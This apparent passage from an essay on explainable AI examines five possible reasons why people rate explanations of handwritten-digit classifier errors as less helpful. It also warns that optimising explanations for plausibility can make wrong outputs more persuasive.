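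The test still shows only where a model fails. Snow could pass because snowy photographs tend to be dark, in which case collecting more pictures of snow in bright light would not help. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* describes a more demanding measure, in which people use explanations to suggest changes to a model and researchers compare its performance before and after. For the misread 6, this could mean removing the odd 0s from the training data, retraining the network and checking whether it now reads similar 6s correctly. If people also rated the explanations before learning the result, researchers could check whether the explanations rated helpful were the ones that led to a successful repair.

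## Five accounts of why the ratings fall

Explanations often fail to help people see why a model went wrong, so a low helpfulness rating for the explanation of an error may be fair. But this can't be the only reason for the helpfulness gap, because FGNS helped people judge outputs more accurately without raising the ratings for explanations of errors. At least five other accounts are possible, and more than one may be true.

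Suppose a network labels a 6 as a 0, and a viewer sees the 6 beside three 0s offered as the explanation. The viewer may give the 0s a low rating for any of five reasons. The output may have been hard to judge, or the label may seem wrong. The 0s may look like poor evidence because they accurately show what misled the network. The viewer may want to know why the network did not answer 6, which pictures of 0s cannot show. Or the 6 may be so odd that no training image closely resembles it, in which case even a correct label would come with poor examples.

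The table shows what rating each account predicts for three kinds of item.

| If ratings depend on | An obvious error | An error the viewer believes | An odd digit with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easy the output is to judge | High | High if the viewer decides easily | Low |
| Whether the viewer agrees with the output | Low | High | High if the viewer agrees |
| How well the evidence supports the label | Low | Varies with the examples | High if the examples match |
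| Whether the explanation covers the right class | Low | High | High |
| How unusual the input is | Low only if the digit is odd | Low only if the digit is odd | Low |

The agreement and missing-right-class accounts lead to almost the same predictions, so an experiment that changes only the digits cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

### Ease of judgement

Ford and Keane suggested that people rate explanations as more helpful when the output is easier to judge. Someone who recognises a neat 6 at once may rate the three 6s shown beside it as helpful, even though they made no difference. If this account is right, explanations of the items that are hardest to judge should get the lowest ratings.

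This works for correct outputs but less well for errors. Explanations of Kannada errors got slightly higher ratings than explanations of MNIST errors, which were easier to spot. FGNS made people faster and more accurate but did not raise the ratings.

The account could still hold if ratings depend on how easy a judgement feels. A person who can't read Kannada might accept a wrong label without noticing any difficulty. But people's response times suggest they hesitated. If "easy" just means that the person felt sure, the account becomes hard to distinguish from one based on agreement, because people may feel surest about the labels they accept.

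Obvious errors would help to separate the ease account from the agreement account. A clearly written 6 labelled 0 is easy to judge, but people will disagree with the label. Ford and Keane could use their existing data to compare errors that people rejected quickly with those they rejected after a long pause. The ease account predicts higher helpfulness ratings for the quick rejections, while the agreement account predicts no such advantage.

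Ease also fits the small gap in Hase and Bansal's study, where students did not have to work out which outputs were wrong.

### Agreement with the output

A viewer may first decide whether the label is right and then rate the explanation to match. The examples look like support for a sound conclusion to someone who accepts the label, and like a bad argument to someone who rejects it. If so, people who mistake an error for a correct output should rate its explanation about as highly as explanations of correct outputs.

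Ratings of language models' reasoning traces fit this prediction. They depended much more on whether readers accepted an answer than on whether it was right. Agreement can also explain why Kannada errors were rated higher, because people accepted more of them.

A theory from cognitive science suggests why people's own judgements might affect how they read an explanation. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people expect an AI to decide as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible label. The theory combines the two steps with Bayes' rule:

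P(c | e) = p(e | c) × P(c) / Σ [p(e | c′) × P(c′)]

Here c is a possible label and e is the saliency map. P(c) is the probability the person assigned, before seeing the map, to the AI having chosen c. p(e | c) is larger the more the map resembles the one the person would draw for c. It equals λ × exp[−λ(1 − s)], where s is the similarity between the two maps, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how quickly the value falls as they become less alike. The sum covers all the labels under consideration.

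Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 73 per cent chance that the network labelled the 6 correctly and a 27 per cent chance that it labelled it 0. The saliency map marks only the loop. Its similarity to the map the viewer would draw is 0.8 for a 0 and 0.3 for a 6. If λ is 4, seeing the map multiplies the viewer's odds of 0 over 6 by e², or about 7.4. The viewer's estimate of the chance that the network labelled the image 0 then rises from 27 to 73 per cent.

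To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 photographs, 59 of which a network had misclassified. Participants chose which of two labels they thought the network had given. One group of 41 saw only the photographs, and another of 46 also saw saliency maps. To learn what maps people would have drawn themselves, the researchers asked other participants to outline the parts of each photograph that they considered important for each label.

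Without saliency maps, people chose the correct label on 73 per cent of trials, although the network had given it for only a third of the photographs. The maps improved people's predictions by 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, but the estimates imply a loss of about 3 points when it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, the maps made people's predictions worse. The theory's predictions correlated strongly with people's answers across the photographs (0.86).

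Yang and colleagues say people find explanations more helpful when the AI is wrong, but they measured how well people predicted the AI's labels and did not collect helpfulness ratings. Their participants also had more to learn from the maps when the AI made an error, because they initially expected it to be right.

If helpfulness ratings measure how much an explanation teaches people about a model's output, they should be higher for errors. In Ford and Keane's experiments, however, people already knew the label, so the examples could not reveal it. People could still compare the examples with the ones they would have chosen themselves. They would probably choose other 6s for both a neat 6 and the misread 6, but the explanation shows 6s only for the neat one and 0s for the misread one. If people rate an explanation by how well it matches their own, they would rate explanations of errors as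 less helpful, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

Violated expectations also seem to matter for trust. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to assess six job applicants using an algorithm's suitability scores, which were accurate for three applicants and 40 per cent too low for the other three. After each assessment, participants rated their trust and how closely the score matched their expectations. Accurate scores raised trust by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, but almost none of that effect remained after the analysis controlled for how unexpected the scores were.

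This does not prove that surprise caused the loss of trust, since participants answered both questions at the same point and may have wanted their answers to agree. Hunsicker and colleagues also registered a different order of causes before settling on this one. And a person can lose trust in an algorithm but still find its explanation helpful.

Agreement with the model does not fully determine the ratings either. If it did, Hase and Bansal's study would have found a large gap, unless participants followed the instruction to disregard correctness. People who rejected a language model's answer also still found a one-sided explanation helpful in three quarters of cases. Perhaps disagreement lowers a rating mainly when the explanation provides little else of use, as may be true of three pictures of 0s.

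### Accurate explanations that look poor

When a network labels a 6 as a 0, it has responded to something most people would not accept as evidence for a 0. An accurate explanation has to show what the network responded to, so its accuracy may make it look poor. Correct predictions can also rest on odd evidence, such as the background of a photograph, but at least some of them will rest on features a person would use too.

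*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* examines at length the problems with judging explanations by their plausibility. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that how a model actually works does not have to look plausible to people. A systematic review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), describes the argument that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the model's accuracy and not the explanation's faithfulness. If this is right, people may rate explanations of errors lower partly because the predictions are wrong.

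This account predicts that explanations of errors will look better when their writer is free to ignore what the model did. That fits the finding that ChatGPT's justifications of right and wrong answers received nearly equal ratings. But readers often could not tell which answers were wrong, so the agreement account would also predict nearly equal ratings.

But explanations of errors do not always look worse. The attention maps that Ray and colleagues tested marked sensible parts of a picture about equally often for right and wrong answers. Similarly, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) report that in their earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, the plausibility of post-hoc explanations did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect predictions. This is not decisive, because post-hoc methods do not always represent a model faithfully, and an unfaithful explanation could look sensible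 whatever the model did.

The form of the explanation probably matters. A saliency map can look reasonable beside a wrong label, but an English reader can see that three 0s do not match a 6. FGNS doesn't settle the question, because its examples are neater 0s but match the misread 6 less closely. If people rate how well the examples match the image, neater examples would not raise the ratings.

Looking unreasonable doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, either. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) cites Gilpin and colleagues, who note that an unreasonable-looking explanation may come from a flaw in the model or in the explanation method. A fair test would use a network with a planted fault, so that the researchers know what causes its errors. They could show one group an accurate explanation of an error and another group a more conventional but false one. If this account is right,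 the accurate explanation would get the lower rating.

### The missing right class

A surprised viewer may be asking why the network did not choose 6, rather than why it chose 0. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a household robot that puts a birthday cake outside because the cake is too big for the fridge. If the owner asks why, the robot could truthfully answer that the cake needs to stay cool. But the owner already knows that, and wants to know why the cake is not in the fridge. Showing three 0s beside the misread 6 has the same weakness, because an English reader already knows what a 0 looks like.

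Interviews for *EUCA* suggest that people want explanations most when a prediction surprises them. In 2019, the researchers spoke to 32 people without technical training about four imagined uses of AI: estimating a house price, predicting the risk of diabetes, driving a car and identifying birds. When the AI's prediction differed from their own, most people wanted an explanation to help resolve the conflict. Many asked for a list of the key features, and one wanted to know "what makes a difference" between the two predictions. When the prediction matched their expectations, people were less interested in an explanation, and some would not look at one.

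If helpfulness ratings measured people's wish for an explanation, they would be higher for errors. The low ratings could instead mean that people looked for something and did not find it. But a few interviewees said they would lose trust after an unexpected prediction and, if confident in their own judgement, would not check the explanation. An English reader who sees a clear 6 may likewise give the 0s a low rating because they seem unnecessary. The interviewees described what they thought they would want and did not rate explanations of real errors.

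This account correctly predicts that FGNS would not close the gap, because FGNS also shows only the network's predicted class. It also predicts a larger gap for familiar digits, since a person who can read the digit has a particular alternative in mind. The agreement account makes both predictions too. To test the two accounts against each other, researchers could add three 6s to the 0s shown beside the misread 6. The viewer would still disagree with the label, so a higher rating would favour the missing-class account. The experiment by Cai and colleagues with misread sketches offers some support for the missing-class account.

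In *That's (not) the output I expected!*, the closest test with explanations in words, Riveiro and Thill (2021) showed 181 people the outputs of a text classifier. Some explanations gave the reason for the output, and others explained why the classifier chose that output instead of another. The first kind suited outputs that people expected. Neither kind seemed appropriate for unexpected outputs, although the contrasting explanations did seem to contain some of what people needed. Mentioning another class may therefore not be enough to raise ratings for errors.

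Riveiro and Thill (2022), in a later study called *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, asked people what explanation they would prefer in various scenarios. Most did not need one when the output matched expectations, but when it did not, people preferred a mechanistic explanation, one about how the system works, though this varied with whether they chose from a list or wrote their own answer. Some viewers of the misread 6 may therefore want to know how the network reads digits in general, which neither 0s nor 6s would show them.

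Even when people want to know about a particular alternative, the system may be unable to identify which one. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking the user or using a record of earlier interactions to estimate what the user does not yet know. Their proposal concerns robots that reason with explicit facts and rules, and they do not test it on image classifiers. A simpler option for a digit classifier would be to show examples from its second most likely class. For the misread 6, that class might well be 6, but if it is not, the viewer would see examples from two wrong classes.

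### Unusual inputs

A network may misread a digit because the digit looks unlike most of its training data. A search of that data will then find few good matches in any class, so the explanation will look poor even if the network labels the digit correctly. On this account, the unusual digit causes both the error and the low rating, and the error itself need not affect the rating.

No study in this area seems to have tested this directly. Ford and Keane's comparisons with average digits do not show how well the neighbours matched each image, because two images can be equally far from an average and still look nothing alike.

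The FGNS study tests this account indirectly. FGNS examples resemble the new image less than the twin system's neighbours do, yet people's ratings were only slightly lower with FGNS. Distance from the image therefore seems to matter less than this account implies. But the study measured resemblance by computer on a separate set of images, and its measure may not reflect how similar two digits look to a person.

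Errors can also affect people's reactions when the inputs are ordinary. Celar and Byrne made an app wrong by reversing its decisions, which didn't make the cases more unusual, but correctness still seemed to affect people's ratings. Hunsicker and colleagues likewise reduced trust by lowering the scores of applicants with unremarkable CVs. Unusual inputs can't explain these results, but they might contribute to the gap in ratings for handwritten digits.

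A better experiment would show everyone the same oddly drawn 6. One group would see the label 0 with the nearest 0s, and another would see the label 6 with the nearest 6s. If the odd shape is responsible, both groups should give low ratings. If only the first group does, the cause must lie in the label or the examples. A third group could see the label 0 with examples of both classes, which would also test whether ratings fall because examples of the right class are missing.

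### What could happen if designers aim for higher ratings

If accurate explanations of errors look poor, a designer can raise their ratings by making them less accurate. For example, the designer could train a separate program to imitate explanations written by people. Jacovi and Goldberg use such a program as an example of making explanations plausible without guaranteeing that they are faithful. Viewers might then give higher ratings because the explanations omit the odd evidence that could have made them suspect an error.

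Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong output "misleading", and they argue against using plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods. They cite a review in which 68 of the 181 papers that evaluated a new method quantitatively had used plausibility. In their comparison of 16 post-hoc methods, choosing a method for its plausibility increased the share of misleading explanations.

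They support this argument with two theorems about people who work with an AI. The first applies to people who accept or reject an output depending on how plausible its explanation is. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the output is right, the person and the AI together cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

For example, suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The person accepts the AI's output 90 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise uses their own answer. Together they are right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 89 per cent of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

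Now suppose the explanations of errors look less convincing, so the person accepts 95 per cent of the right outputs but only 50 per cent of the wrong ones. Accepting right outputs gives a correct answer in 85.5 per cent of all cases. In another 3.6 per cent of all cases, the person rejects a right output but still answers correctly, and in 4 per cent the person rejects a wrong output and answers correctly. The total is 93.1 per cent, which is higher than the person or the model achieves alone.

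One of the second theorem's conditions for this kind of improvement is that explanations of right outputs be more plausible than explanations of wrong ones. So if helpfulness ratings partly measure plausibility, some gap in helpfulness is desirable. Doshi-Velez and Kim's ideal of an evaluation that does not depend on whether the prediction is correct may suit a test of faithfulness, but it would be a poor goal for ratings of how convincing an explanation looks.

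The theorems leave out what people know apart from the explanation. An English reader can reject the label 0 for a clear 6 however convincing the 0s look, so the danger is greater for people who rely on the explanation, such as those who can't read Kannada.

People also sometimes miss signs that an explanation is wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues gave half their participants bar charts showing how much each qualification had counted towards an applicant's score. When a score was too low, the chart was wrong in the same direction. In one case, it showed an above-average final grade counting strongly against the applicant. The researchers expected people to notice the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV, but those who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who did not. An implausible explanation is therefore useful as a warning only if people check it against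 the input.

A designer could reply that people may not read an explanation they expect to be useless. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation has to be plausible before people can understand it, and that they have to understand it before it can be useful. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) also keeps plausibility as a goal, because it can make explanations easier to accept and interpret. Ford and Keane's participants had to rate every explanation, so the studies can't show how many people would ignore them in ordinary use.

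This is a good reason to make explanations of errors clearer, but not to make the wrong label more convincing. Jin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that has to tell bees from flies. A heat map that marks a flower leaves the viewer guessing, while a caption naming the flower shows what the network used, even though a flower is not good evidence for a bee. A designer could similarly mark the loop that the misread 6 shares with the three 0s. The viewer might find this more helpful and still see that the label is wrong.

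Ratings alone would not show which kind of improvement a designer had made, so researchers would also need to measure how well people detect errors. If people rate explanations of errors higher but catch fewer errors, the new explanations are probably more persuasive without being more useful. Researchers should analyse the results separately for people with different levels of knowledge, because plausibility depends on the reader's expertise, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues for language models' explanations of themselves. To test whether low ratings lead people to stop reading, they could also hide each explanation until the viewer asks for it and record how often people open the explanations of right and wrong outputs.
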